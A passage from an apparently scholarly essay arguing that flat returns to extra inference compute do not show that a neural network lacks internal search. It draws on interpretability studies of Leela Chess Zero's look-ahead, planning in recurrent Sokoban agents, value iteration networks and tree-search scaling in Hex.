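Suppose a programmer fixes the number of sweeps at five and replaces the loop with five copies of the calculation in a row. The result can be a neural network. *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) points out that one sweep of value iteration has the same form as two standard network operations. The first is a convolution, which computes a weighted sum over each cell's neighbours and here produces one score for each move. The second takes the maximum of those scores. A stack of five such layers performs five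 sweeps, and the layers' outputs are the last five rows of the table.

The compiled network compares the same moves as before, using the same predicted rewards, and sends the agent in the same direction from every cell. But it no longer has a counter that can be set to six, so an agent six cells from the reward gets no guidance, however long it waits. Running the network again produces the same five rows. The network still searches, but its returns to added inference compute are flat because a programmer removed the loop.

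A programmer who understood the network could copy one of its layers and add it as a sixth. That would work here because all five layers perform the same calculation. But the programmer would already have to know that the layers were doing value iteration, which a returns curve was supposed to reveal.

Tamar and colleagues built the repeated structure into their networks and trained the rest, including the rewards and transitions. In one experiment, they trained the network on optimal moves for grid maps with random obstacles. They chose the number of sweeps in proportion to the size of the grid, so that information could travel from the goal to every other cell. The trained networks performed better on new maps than ordinary networks did, and Tamar and colleagues attribute this to a learned, explicit planning computation. The results support that explanation but don't prove it, because a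 trained network could use the same layers for something else.

The corridor example also bears on an old proposal for recognising thinking. In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg criticised the idea of giving a robot a ready-made action for every situation it might meet. With n yes-or-no sensors there are 2^n situations, so 30 sensors give more than a billion. Ginsberg calculated that the number of components in a circuit for a typical plan of this kind would also grow roughly as 2^n, and argued that a robot must therefore do some of its thinking at the time of action. He added that an agent using an approximate version of such a plan would find it extremely hard to use extra resources to do better, and suggested that the ability to do so was "a reasonable definition of the distinction between cognitive and noncognitive behavior".

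By that definition, the loop is cognitive and the compiled network is not, even though they perform the same arithmetic. Ginsberg's criterion is useful, but as a test for the anytime property. His counting argument does not rule out planning by the compiled network, since it applies to a typical plan, and some plans are regular enough for a small circuit to compute. He acknowledged that in one design he discussed, the circuitry that processed the sensor readings might do the planning itself.

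### Where neural networks fit

Inference in a feed-forward network has a fixed cost because every input passes through the same series of layers, and so takes the same number of sequential steps. In that respect the network resembles the compiled corridor network, although it may do nothing like value iteration. Dean and Boddy observed that a procedure with one-shot improvement performs well when the available time hardly varies and the designer has tuned the procedure to it. A feed-forward network has the same number of layers during and after training, so training does not reward it for having a usable answer early or for being able to use more time.

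Recurrent networks are closer to value iteration, since they apply the same layers repeatedly and an experimenter can usually run another pass. But a recurrent network can accept extra compute without being an anytime algorithm. Value iteration is mathematically guaranteed to benefit from another sweep, whereas the effect of another pass through a recurrent network depends on what the network learned, and some networks get worse when they run for longer than they did in training.

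A language model that writes out its reasoning runs a fixed series of layers to produce each token, then adds the token to its input and runs them again. The number of layers per token never changes, but the model can write more tokens before it answers. If it states a provisional answer early and keeps improving it, it behaves like an anytime algorithm. If it plans its reasoning around a stated token limit, it is closer to a contract algorithm, and an experimenter who cuts it off early may get no answer. In both cases, extra tokens don't add layers to any single pass. If writing more doesn't improve the results, that is evidence about the written reasoning. A search that begins and ends within a single pass could exist whether or not the results improve.

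Monte Carlo tree search is the easiest example of an anytime algorithm, since the program running it can stop it after any simulation and still have a move to play. Much of the intuition that search benefits from extra compute comes from systems like this, which were designed to use whatever time was available.

If a system can accept more compute, a flat curve can show that it doesn't behave as an anytime algorithm over the range tested, provided the test is large enough to detect an improvement. The system might still improve beyond that range, or if it knew its budget in advance. Concluding that the system does not search would also require a reason to think that any search inside it would have the anytime property, and a flat curve doesn't provide one.

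## Fixed-depth networks, which cannot take extra compute

Because a feed-forward network runs every input through the same layers, its output for an input x is

f(x) = f_L(… f_2(f_1(x)) …)

where each f_i is one layer and the designer chooses L, the number of layers, before training. Ten times the computation could only mean ten passes, and since the input and the weights stay the same, so does the output. If an experimenter insisted on plotting performance against the number of passes, the result would be a horizontal line.

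Any function f would produce that line, whether the network relies on memorised patterns or, like the five-layer corridor network, searches in every pass. The flat-returns argument works only if the extra compute can reach the search, which this design prevents. Anyone who knows a network is feed-forward can draw its curve without running a test, so the curve can't help them decide whether the network searches.

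A feed-forward agent also cannot use extra compute, even if it acts over many time steps. Researchers can give a recurrent Sokoban agent thinking steps, during which it must stand still while its network keeps computing. These steps don't help a feed-forward agent, because the board stays the same and each pass repeats the same computation.

The corridor network searches because a programmer built it to. Chess provides the most detailed evidence on whether training ever produces a network that does something similar in a single pass.

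### Look-ahead in Leela's policy network

Jenner and colleagues studied the network that proposes moves for Leela Chess Zero, without the tree search that normally uses it. The network is a transformer, like most language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It processes the 64 squares of the board as a language model processes the words in a sequence, so every square has its own activations in every layer. At the end, the network scores each legal move using only the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, then turns the scores into probabilities. A chess bot that used a slightly smaller network of this kind, without tree search, reached ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess, far better than most amateurs.

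*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains how Leela's fixed-depth network learns. Leela plays games against itself using tree search, and the network learns to predict the share of search visits each move received. In Millidge's terms, the network is an amortised optimiser, trained to predict the result of a search.

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions in which look-ahead was likely to matter. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line of at least three moves. (A move here is one player's turn, so the third move is the player's follow-up to the opponent's reply.) They then discarded a puzzle if any of these conditions applied:

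- A much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the line. Simple heuristics might be enough for such a puzzle.
- Leela gave less than 50% probability to any of those moves. A network that misses the best line has no reason to represent it.
- The small network gave less than 50% probability to the opponent's reply. The follow-up would then be hard to predict even in principle.

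About 22,500 puzzles remained, and many involve sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square because the opponent captures the piece that just moved, compared with 47% of the original puzzles.

In the patching experiment, which swapped in activations from a slightly altered position, the researchers measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell. The log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. Patching the most damaging other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, lowered them by only 0.55 on average. For a move that started at 50%, a fall of 1.88 would reduce the probability to 13%, while a fall of 0.55 would reduce it to about 37%.

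The important square also changes from layer to layer. In early layers it is the altered square, the only place the two inputs differ. In middle layers it is the landing square of the third move, and in late layers it is the landing square of the first move. We would expect this order if the network computes something about the follow-up and then uses it to score the immediate move.

Jenner and colleagues found an attention head, L12H12, that seems to carry the information across. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that copy information between positions, here between squares, and each head computes a weight for every pair of squares (64 × 64 = 4,096). In 29.8% of puzzles, the weight for carrying information from the third move's landing square to the first move's was the largest in L12H12. Setting that one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5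 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect across the whole set. However, the pattern reversed in the minority of puzzles in which the first two moves land on different squares, so L12H12 may have other functions there.

Other heads have weights that follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could help the network compute what the rook would do from its new square. The researchers blocked the information that these heads carry out of that square, but left the connection for the rook move intact. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

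Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land by comparing the activations at the first move's landing square with those at every other square. After layer 12, it was right 92% of the time on puzzles it hadn't been trained on, against 15% for probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights. By itself, the probe's accuracy could reflect information that the network ignores, but the patching and attention results show that the network uses information stored at the same square.

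These results apply to puzzles selected for difficulty, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the analyses on 8,648 puzzles that the same network gets wrong and found similar patterns with somewhat smaller effects. Look-ahead can therefore occur even when later layers override it.

### One line, several lines or a learned pattern

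Cruz examined how far ahead the network looks, and whether it considers more than the single line that Jenner and colleagues followed.

The effects fade with each further move. Patching the fifth move's landing square mattered a great deal in some types of puzzle and hardly at all in others. For the seventh move, which is the player's fourth after three by the opponent, patching had a small effect, and a probe did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of how far ahead the network looks.

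To study alternatives, Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Each first move also had to lead to a predictable reply and follow-up, and only about 600 puzzles met all the requirements. Disrupting the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, whichever line was disrupted. This would be expected if each first move draws support from its own continuation and the two compete. But Cruz analysed the puzzles in groups of 36 to 111, and the strength of the effect varied between groups.

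More recently, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They broke its activations down into features, many of which match recognisable chess facts, such as which squares an enemy rook defends. For each of the network's two preferred moves in a position, they listed the 100 features with the most influence on that move's probability. They divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features per list of 100. When the network strongly preferred one move, the average was only 1.63%.

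Lin and colleagues interpret this as parallel reasoning about different moves. The separation is real, but it may have a simpler cause. The network computes each move's score from that move's own two squares, so different features could matter for different moves even if the network only recognised a familiar pattern around each one.

Leela's network meets part of the definition of search, since it always has several candidates and scores them by giving every legal move a probability. It is unclear whether it scores them *by predicted outcome*. Jenner and colleagues show that information about a later move affects the score of the present one, and Cruz's results suggest that this can happen for two rival moves at once. If that information amounts to a prediction of how each line turns out, the network carries out a small search.

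*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a LessWrong post, questions whether Leela searches. On this view, Leela has learned patterns that span several moves. For example, it might recognise a position where a sacrifice works if a rook can later reach a certain square. That square would be part of the pattern, so patching it would impair the network's output and a probe could detect it, even though the network had not worked through any consequences.

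The author tested this with the network's second output, a prediction of the game's result. A person who finds a forced checkmate by calculation becomes confident of winning, however bad the position looked at first. The test used 1,895 composed chess problems with only one winning move, most of them forced mates. The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half. But for the mates it solved, it estimated only about a 40% chance of winning, regardless of the mate's length, compared with about 30% for those it missed. It also solved long mates more often than short ones, though long ones should be harder for someone calculating move by move. The author concluded that deliberate calculation contributes little to Leela's strength, but conceded that the results also fit a mix of pattern recognition and look-ahead.

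A member of Jenner's team replied that the problems were probably so hard that the network often found the first move by luck, because it looked natural. The team had tried to exclude such cases by filtering the problems with a smaller network. The team member also accepted that look-ahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength. Cruz admits that his methods cannot definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

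The experiment with the rook heads counts against a crude version of the pattern theory, because it blocked only the consequences of the third move and still did great damage. But a sufficiently detailed pattern might include those consequences too, and at some point using such a pattern becomes hard to distinguish from looking ahead. There is therefore strong evidence that Leela looks ahead and some evidence that it considers several lines, but no proof that it searches in the strict sense.

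The case against relying on flat returns holds without that proof, because the network's curve is flat whether Leela compares several lines of play, follows one, or recognises elaborate patterns. Researchers learned what they know about its look-ahead by examining and changing its activations, and they could have learned none of it from the curve.

### Planning across the layers of a Sokoban agent

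In an appendix to their study of a recurrent Sokoban agent, Bush and colleagues also looked for planning in a feed-forward network. They built the network from 24 residual blocks. Each block applies two small convolutions, each followed by normalisation, and adds the result to its input. No block downsamples its input, so the activations keep the layout of the puzzle's eight-by-eight grid. They trained the network by reinforcement learning on 250 million steps of play, without giving it a model of the game.

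Bush and colleagues used two kinds of linear probe on each square. One predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does. The other predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions form a route, which the researchers treat as the agent's plan.

The probes for box pushes became more accurate up to about layer 10 and then less accurate, while the probes for the agent's own steps improved until about layer 16. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network first computes where the boxes should go and then how the agent must walk to push them there. Although the network has no loop, successive layers seem to refine a plan, much as the corridor network's layers carry out successive sweeps.

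They also drew the box plans in each of the first ten layers, at the opening step of four puzzles. By the tenth layer, two of the four plans would have solved the puzzle. In one of these, the plan in the early layers sent both left-hand boxes to the same target. Only one of the boxes could feasibly reach another target, and the plan in later layers sent it there. This looks like evaluating and repairing a plan, which would meet Bush and colleagues' looser standard for planning, but it isn't a comparison of two complete plans.

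To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues added the directions the probes had learned to the network's activations and checked whether the agent followed the new route. The edits worked very well at the first layer, even though the probes read the plans more accurately in later layers. They suggest that the network forms a rough plan at once, when it is easiest to change, and refines it afterwards. They had to multiply the added vectors by four to get these results, and an edit that large could affect more than the plan.

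Bush and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and with one agent and four illustrated puzzles it is much more limited than the evidence on Leela. But it comes from a different type of network that learned a different game from rewards alone, whereas Leela learned to imitate a tree search.

### How much search could fit in one pass

In his post on direct and amortised optimisation, Millidge doubts that a fixed-length pass could easily contain a powerful optimiser. Direct optimisers typically need many iterations, he argues, and current networks have neither recurrence nor support for the branching that tree search requires. He thinks an optimiser might instead form across several passes, as when a language model writes text that its later passes read.

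A commenter on the post thought Millidge was too confident about what direct optimisers require. The commenter argued that the idea that they need recurrence and iteration comes mostly from graph search, and doubted that anyone knows what architecture they need. The commenter also called the space of feed-forward networks "surprisingly large and rich" and said a direct optimiser might exist there. Another commenter thought meaningful deliberation plausibly needs some kind of iteration, but made an exception for extremely deep networks.

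The corridor network shows that layers can replace iterations, so fixed depth rules out only searches that need more successive steps than the network has layers. Searching several lines of play may not need extra layers, because each layer of Leela updates all 64 squares at once and could advance those lines together.

Still, a fixed pass has limited room for search, and theoretical results also restrict how much search a network of bounded depth can express. With 30 legal moves in every position, there are 27,000 possible lines of three moves, and the chess evidence doesn't suggest that Leela examines more than a handful. The evidence so far is compatible both with Millidge's claim, which concerns powerful optimisers, and with the commenter's point that feed-forward networks may contain direct optimisers of some kind. But it is now harder to assume that a fixed pass contains no search at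 all. If Millidge is right, the reason is the architecture, and a flat returns curve would not strengthen his argument.

### Three ways to add compute anyway

An experimenter can still spend more computation on a problem by wrapping or extending a feed-forward network. *Wrapping* leaves the network unchanged and uses other code to call it more often or process its outputs, as in tree search and repeated sampling. *Extending* changes the network so that a single pass takes more steps, for example by running some of its layers twice. Both methods can produce a returns curve, but the curve describes the wrapped or extended system rather than the original pass.

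When the full Leela engine runs more tree-search simulations, it evaluates more positions, but each position still gets one pass through the same 15 layers. Ruoss and colleagues measured a rise from 2292 to 2858 Elo, which shows that the search program makes good use of the network's evaluations. A program can also search using evaluations that involve no look-ahead, such as a count of the pieces on each side.

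The size of the gain is no better a guide. In the earlier set of 100 puzzles, 40 require one move of look-ahead, 35 require two, 15 require three and 10 require four. Network P can look one move ahead in a single pass, and network Q can look two moves ahead. A wrapper that tries every legal move before calling the network adds one move of look-ahead to each.

| Network | Solved alone | Solved with the wrapper | Gain |
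|---|---|---|---|
| P (one move ahead) | 40 | 75 | 35 |
| Q (two moves ahead) | 75 | 90 | 15 |

Network Q does more inside its pass and gains less from the wrapper, because it already solves many of the puzzles that the wrapper would have added. The order would reverse on a set of 10 one-move puzzles, 10 two-move puzzles and 80 three-move puzzles, where P would gain 10 and Q would gain 80. Each network's gain depends on how many puzzles are slightly too long for the network to solve alone, and is weak evidence of how it solves the others.

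Running layers 8 to 12 twice would lengthen the pass, which comes closer to giving an internal search more time. This works for the corridor network because all its layers perform the same calculation. Leela's layers have separate weights, and each learned to process the output of the one before. At the start of the second run, layer 8 would receive the output of layer 12, a kind of input it never received in training. If the network then played worse, the most likely explanation would be this mismatch, and the network could still have been searching when its layers ran in their original order. Training a deeper network from scratch avoids the mismatch, but the deeper network may learn a different method. Filler tokens, which are meaningless symbols in a language model's text, give the model more positions to compute on but don't add layers to a pass.

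Sandmann and colleagues shortened the forward pass instead. They switched off every layer after a given point, sent the activations straight to the output stage, and let the resulting players compete in a tournament.

| Last layer in use | Elo when playing the top move |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
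| Full network | 2268 |

In the tournament results, the rating rises by only 89 points between layers 5 and 10. Yet Jenner and colleagues found that the middle layers, including layer 10, hold important information at the landing square of the third move. One likely reason for the small gain is that the output stage scores a move from the squares where it starts and lands, so information about the third move is of little use until later layers carry it to those squares. Even a curve that tracks rating layer by layer inside the network can therefore be nearly flat where look-ahead is under way.

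**Repeated sampling.** Leela's network outputs a probability for each move, so a program can sample many moves from a single pass. What we can learn from the samples depends on how the program chooses among them.

Suppose a fixed-depth network draws many moves at random from its output probabilities and plays the most frequent one. With enough draws, this will be the move it gave the highest probability, which anyone could have read from the first pass. Sandmann and colleagues rated the full network at 2268 when it always played its top move and at 1367 when it drew one move from those probabilities. The gap is large, but only a rough guide because the ratings come from different sets of games. Playing strength should therefore rise steeply with more draws and then level off. The rise would come from removing random errors, with no added search.

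Suppose instead that the program has a reliable way to check each answer and stops when it finds a correct one. If the network gives the right move a probability of p, the chance that at least one of n draws is right is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a single draw succeeds with probability p = 13%, at least one of ten draws succeeds about 75% of the time, and at least one of fifty 99.9% of the time. A table of stored probabilities would give exactly the same curve as a network that computed those probabilities by looking ahead. The program generates several answers, scores them with the checker and chooses by score, so the system does search, but outside the network.

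## A recurrent Sokoban agent whose returns rise, flatten and fall

Unlike a feed-forward network, a recurrent one can take extra compute. The best-studied example is a family of agents that play Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. Researchers have measured how these agents respond to extra time and traced much of their internal computation, so we can compare the returns curve with what happens inside the agents.

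In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and a box in the mouth of a corridor may block off everything behind it. One early mistake can therefore make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight playing area surrounded by walls.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the agents and a large collection of levels, graded unfiltered, medium and hard, in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). To make the medium set, they generated new levels and kept those that a simpler trained agent failed ten times in a row. They made the hard set by filtering again with a stronger agent.

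### Nine layers for every move

The agent's network is called DRC(3,3), short for "deep repeated ConvLSTM". A ConvLSTM layer keeps a memory for each square of the board and updates it using the memories of neighbouring squares. The network has three of these layers, each with its own weights, and runs the whole stack three times before every move. Each run is called a tick. If s is the memory, i is the network's encoding of the current board and f is one run through the stack, the memory at move t is

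s_t = f(f(f(s_(t−1), i_t), i_t), i_t)

so every move gets 3 × 3 = 9 layers of sequential computation. A final stage then turns the memory into a choice of action.

During a thinking step, the board stays the same but the memory changes, so the next three ticks continue from where the last three ended. Six thinking steps add 18 ticks, or 54 layers of sequential computation.

Guez and colleagues gave the network no model of how boxes move and no planning procedure. They trained it with model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that the agent earns more reward. In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, the agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 0.1 for every step.

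### Thinking time as a mark of planning

Many definitions of planning require explicit deliberation with a model of the world. Guez and colleagues asked whether such a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate this deliberation almost perfectly. They chose instead to judge planning by three behaviours. A planning agent should generalise easily to new situations, learn from relatively little data, and make good use of extra thinking time. They described the third as "the more the algorithm thinks, the better its performance should be", which is almost the first premise of the flat-returns argument.

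The agent did well on the first two marks. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of the unfiltered test levels. A value iteration network, whose layers are designed for planning, solved 56%. When Guez and colleagues trained the agent on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a smaller DRC agent with one layer and one tick.

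To test the third mark, they made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each medium level. Five networks, tested on the same 5,000 levels, improved by about 5%. They concluded that the agent refines its strategy through a series of identical steps, as a planning algorithm would.

A standard LSTM, a simpler recurrent network without the spatial layout, showed no such improvement. Its flat curve is hard to interpret because the LSTM may not have planned at all, or it may have formed whatever plan it could in its first few steps and gained nothing from more steps.

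The choice of medium levels also mattered because the DRC agent failed only 1% of the unfiltered levels. Thinking time could have raised its score there by at most one percentage point, regardless of how the agent worked.

### What changes while the agent stands still

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) agent and read its plans with the two kinds of probe described earlier, one for box pushes and one for the agent's own steps. They gave the agent five thinking steps, or 15 ticks, at the start of each of 1,000 levels and applied the probes after each tick. In all three layers, the probes' predictions matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well over the 15 ticks.

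Taufeeque and colleagues found the same with similar probes. The plans grew longer as well as more accurate, and the probe for box pushes predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. Levels the agent solved only after more thinking steps also tended to have longer solutions.

Bush and colleagues built a set of levels to show what the extra steps contribute. Each has a corridor with a target at its entrance and a box beside that target. A second box and target lie at the far end. The agent starts next to the first box and can earn an immediate reward by pushing it onto the target, but that blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. It has to push the box aside instead. They built 80 levels for each corridor length.

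| Corridor length | Thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half the levels |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

Bush and colleagues show the plan developing in five of the longest levels, where it grows backwards from the far end of the corridor, a little at a time. When it reaches the mouth, the agent's planned first move changes from the fatal push to the correct one. Until then, extra ticks extend the plan without changing the outcome. The returns curve for each of these levels therefore stays flat and then jumps once, even though the plan grows steadily.

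Ordinary levels show a similar pattern. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at the levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but failed with none. Without the thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

To check that the plans influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues edited them. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its vector for the direction of travel to those at the start of the long one. With these edits in the third layer, the agent solved the level by the long walk in 98.8% of cases and by the long push in 80.6%. Edits of the same size using untrained probes succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%.

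They also edited the agent's plans in 200 further corridor levels. Without the edit, the agent solved none of these levels without thinking steps and the vast majority with them. Writing part of the correct plan into its activations let it solve levels of this kind without thinking steps. The edit had the same effect as the thinking steps, which is good evidence that those steps help by completing the plan.

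Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard levels. When they edited the planned direction of a box, the agent pushed it that way in 49.3% of cases. The agent often didn't follow an edit that would have trapped the box. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82.5%.

### Pacing

The trained agent sometimes walks in a small circle and returns to its starting square without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels and argue that most serve as thinking time.

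Most cycles begin within the first five steps of a level, when an unfinished plan is most dangerous. The agent's plans are also worse at the start of a cycle, with an F1 score of about 51 out of 100, compared with about 68 at comparable moments elsewhere. They then improve by 0.96 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 outside them. These are averages, and some cycles bring no unusual improvement.

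The researchers also forced the agent to think for six steps at the start of a level, which removed about 75% of the early cycles. In another test, they made the agent stand still when it was about to begin a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves as before for 30 steps or more. Finally, they retrained the agent with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller they made this penalty, the more standing still replaced walking in circles.

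Because the agent can pace, it has time to think even in a test with zero forced thinking steps. The returns curve therefore measures only the benefit of adding forced steps to the time the agent already takes. An agent that paced for exactly as long as each level required would gain nothing from forced thinking steps, but it would fail many levels if an experimenter prevented it from pacing.

### How the gain changes with training

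Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read its plans and how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved when given five thinking steps. The two measures were strongly correlated. The earliest copies had poorly formed plans and gained little from the thinking steps.

This is some of the best evidence that a returns curve can track planning. But an agent improves in many ways early in training, so two measures could rise together without one causing the other. The edits to the agent's plans are better evidence of cause and effect.

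Taufeeque and colleagues followed their agent for longer, comparing its results with eight thinking steps and with none. Most of the gain from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps. After that, the gain on hard levels grew slightly until about 200 million steps and then levelled off, while the gain on medium levels slowly shrank. They speculate that the agent develops better heuristics for when to think on medium levels, which makes it less short-sighted by default. Pacing would fit this explanation, since an agent that gives itself time to think at the right moments needs forced thinking steps less.

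Bush and colleagues could read the plans slightly better after the full 250 million steps of training than after 50 million, so there is no sign that the plans fade. The correlation they found early in training may not last, since plans can become clearer while the gain on medium levels shrinks. This comparison is only suggestive, however, because it involves two separately trained agents.

### Planning or search?

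Both teams agree that the agent forms plans and acts on them. They disagree about whether it searches.

Bush and colleagues see a strong resemblance between the agent's planning and parallel bidirectional search, which works forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two searches meet. The agent's plans grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. If two boxes have the same target in an early plan, a later plan often sends one of them elsewhere. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route in the middle of a level, the plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan only sometimes changed to use it. These examples are striking, but they come from hand-built levels, and an agent can revise a plan without comparing it with another.

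As mentioned earlier, Taufeeque and colleagues conclude in one version of their paper that the evidence strongly suggests search. In a more cautious version, they call the evidence for a plan strong but the evidence for search "very limited", and they list the absence of explicit search as a low-confidence finding. They report there that they trained a probe to find the value of each plan and failed. They also found no sign that the network represents several plans at once, and no mechanism for choosing between them. The number of thinking steps a level required did not correlate with the number of positions that the search algorithm A\* examined on it, though they add that the agent might still search using a different heuristic.

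Some of the same researchers later studied the network's weights directly in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) and found that they could read the plan without probes. Each layer's memory consists of 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. Many channels represent a direction. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The researchers identified 59 of these path channels, some for boxes, some for the agent and some for combinations of directions. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

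The weights between path channels show how a plan develops:

1. Weights that respond to the picture of the board start short paths at boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend each path to the next square, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They favour straight lines, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The weights that extend paths also carry these numbers back along a path that has run into an obstacle, which erases its last few steps and lets another path develop. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call this a form of backtracking.
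4. Where two paths leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

They tested the last mechanism on a level with two equally good routes for one box. At first, both routes appeared in the network with similar strength. Within two steps, the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers deleted the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. They found the same mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately.

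The network can hold two candidate routes at once and choose between them, which is much of what the earlier study couldn't find. It is less clear whether the network scores routes by predicted outcome. A route gains strength from a target and loses it at an obstacle, which is a rough prediction of whether the route will work. But its strength doesn't depend on its length, even though every step reduces the reward. The network usually chooses shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner.

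Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues compare these activations to a value function, which estimates future reward, and conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, with a learned planning process and learned values. That is a strong claim about a network they say they only partly understand. They found no clear meaning for 21 of its 96 channels, and they showed it choosing between two routes for a single box, not between two complete solutions. Still, the 2025 results support Bush and colleagues' interpretation. The agent generates alternatives, rejects some that fail and chooses among others, which comes close to the strict definition of search.

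### Where the curve is flat

A tester unfamiliar with this work could easily get a flat curve from the same kind of agent, for example by choosing the wrong amount of extra time. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps increased the success rate by 4.7%, with a slight drop beyond 16 steps. The 2025 paper gives the same 4.7% for an agent that receives the first board ten times. If both figures are right, a tester who compared six steps with ten would see almost no change, and one who started at 16 might see a small loss.

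The mechanism in the path channels may explain why the gain levels off. Once a route connects a box to a target and has suppressed competing routes, further ticks change little. The later decline is harder to explain. In a possibly related experiment, Bush and colleagues removed the agent's figure from the levels they showed the network. It still formed plans to move the boxes, but in some of these levels the plan vanished after many steps. They offer no explanation, and a plan may not disappear in the same way when the agent is present but has to wait.

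The choice of levels matters just as much. A test that used only the shortest corridors, or added only one step on levels that need three, could miss most of the benefit. The agent's stage of training matters too. Early in training, extra steps may help little because the agent's plans are poor. Later, they may help less on medium levels because the agent already thinks at the right times. The two results could look the same on a graph, although the agents differ greatly in how well they plan.

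Flat returns are plainest on larger boards. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) replaced the agent's output stage so that it could play on boards of any size, then tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved every zigzag on boards up to 15 by 15 squares. From 16 by 16 upwards it failed, and no number of thinking steps helped. Returns on those boards are therefore flat at zero, even though the same network plans its way through slightly smaller zigzags.

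In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, and the agent solved a 40-by-40 level. They explain that the stronger weights let the network keep longer paths stable. If the agent failed on the zigzags because its long paths were unstable, the network already had a mechanism for planning a route through them, but its longest paths faded before they were complete, and extra time could not prevent that.

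## Search that has reached its limit or does not improve the answer

Researchers had to infer search in the Sokoban agent from its activations, and they still disagree about whether to call it search. Tree-search programs definitely search, because people wrote the search into their code. Yet giving them more inference compute can also fail to improve their results. The search may already have found everything there is to find, or its scores may be too unreliable for further search to help. A later stage may also discard what the search found, and there is evidence that this happens inside a trained network.

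### Nothing left to find

A program can play tic-tac-toe by minimax, the standard way to search a two-player game. It follows every line of play to the end, labels each final position a win, draw or loss, and works backwards to value the earlier positions. Each position takes the value of the continuation that is best for the program if it is the program's turn, or worst for the program if it is the opponent's. The program then plays the move with the highest value.

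Tic-tac-toe has nine possible first moves, eight replies to each, and so on. Even if we count every order of moves separately and continue past early wins, the tree contains only 986,410 positions. A computer that examines a million positions per second can search the whole tree in under a second and play perfectly. It plays no better with ten seconds, so its performance curve from one second to ten is as flat as that of a printed list of correct replies.

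A program can also run out of room to improve without examining every line. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, studied this in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. They extended an earlier experiment by Jones, testing AlphaZero agents of different sizes with different amounts of tree search. Playing strength fitted the formula

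Elo = E + σ₁(log C) + σ₂(log M)

where C is training compute, M is the number of positions in the search tree, E is a constant, and σ₁ and σ₂ are S-shaped curves. An S-curve is nearly flat at both ends. A tester could therefore see little gain from extra search because the agent searches far too little for the difference to matter, or because it already plays almost perfectly.

The formula also shows how far search and training can replace each other. For weak agents, about 40 times as much search made up for a tenfold cut in training. For strong agents, about 40 times as much training made up for a thirteenfold cut in search. Close to perfect play, this trade-off suddenly disappears, and only one combination of training and search reaches the target with the least of both.

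Search still matters near perfect play. Villalobos and Atkinson found that larger networks alone could not bring agents closer than about 500 Elo points to perfect play, and that the agents needed more search to improve further. A perfect agent of this kind would depend on its search even though more search could not improve its play.

### MuZero in Go and Atari

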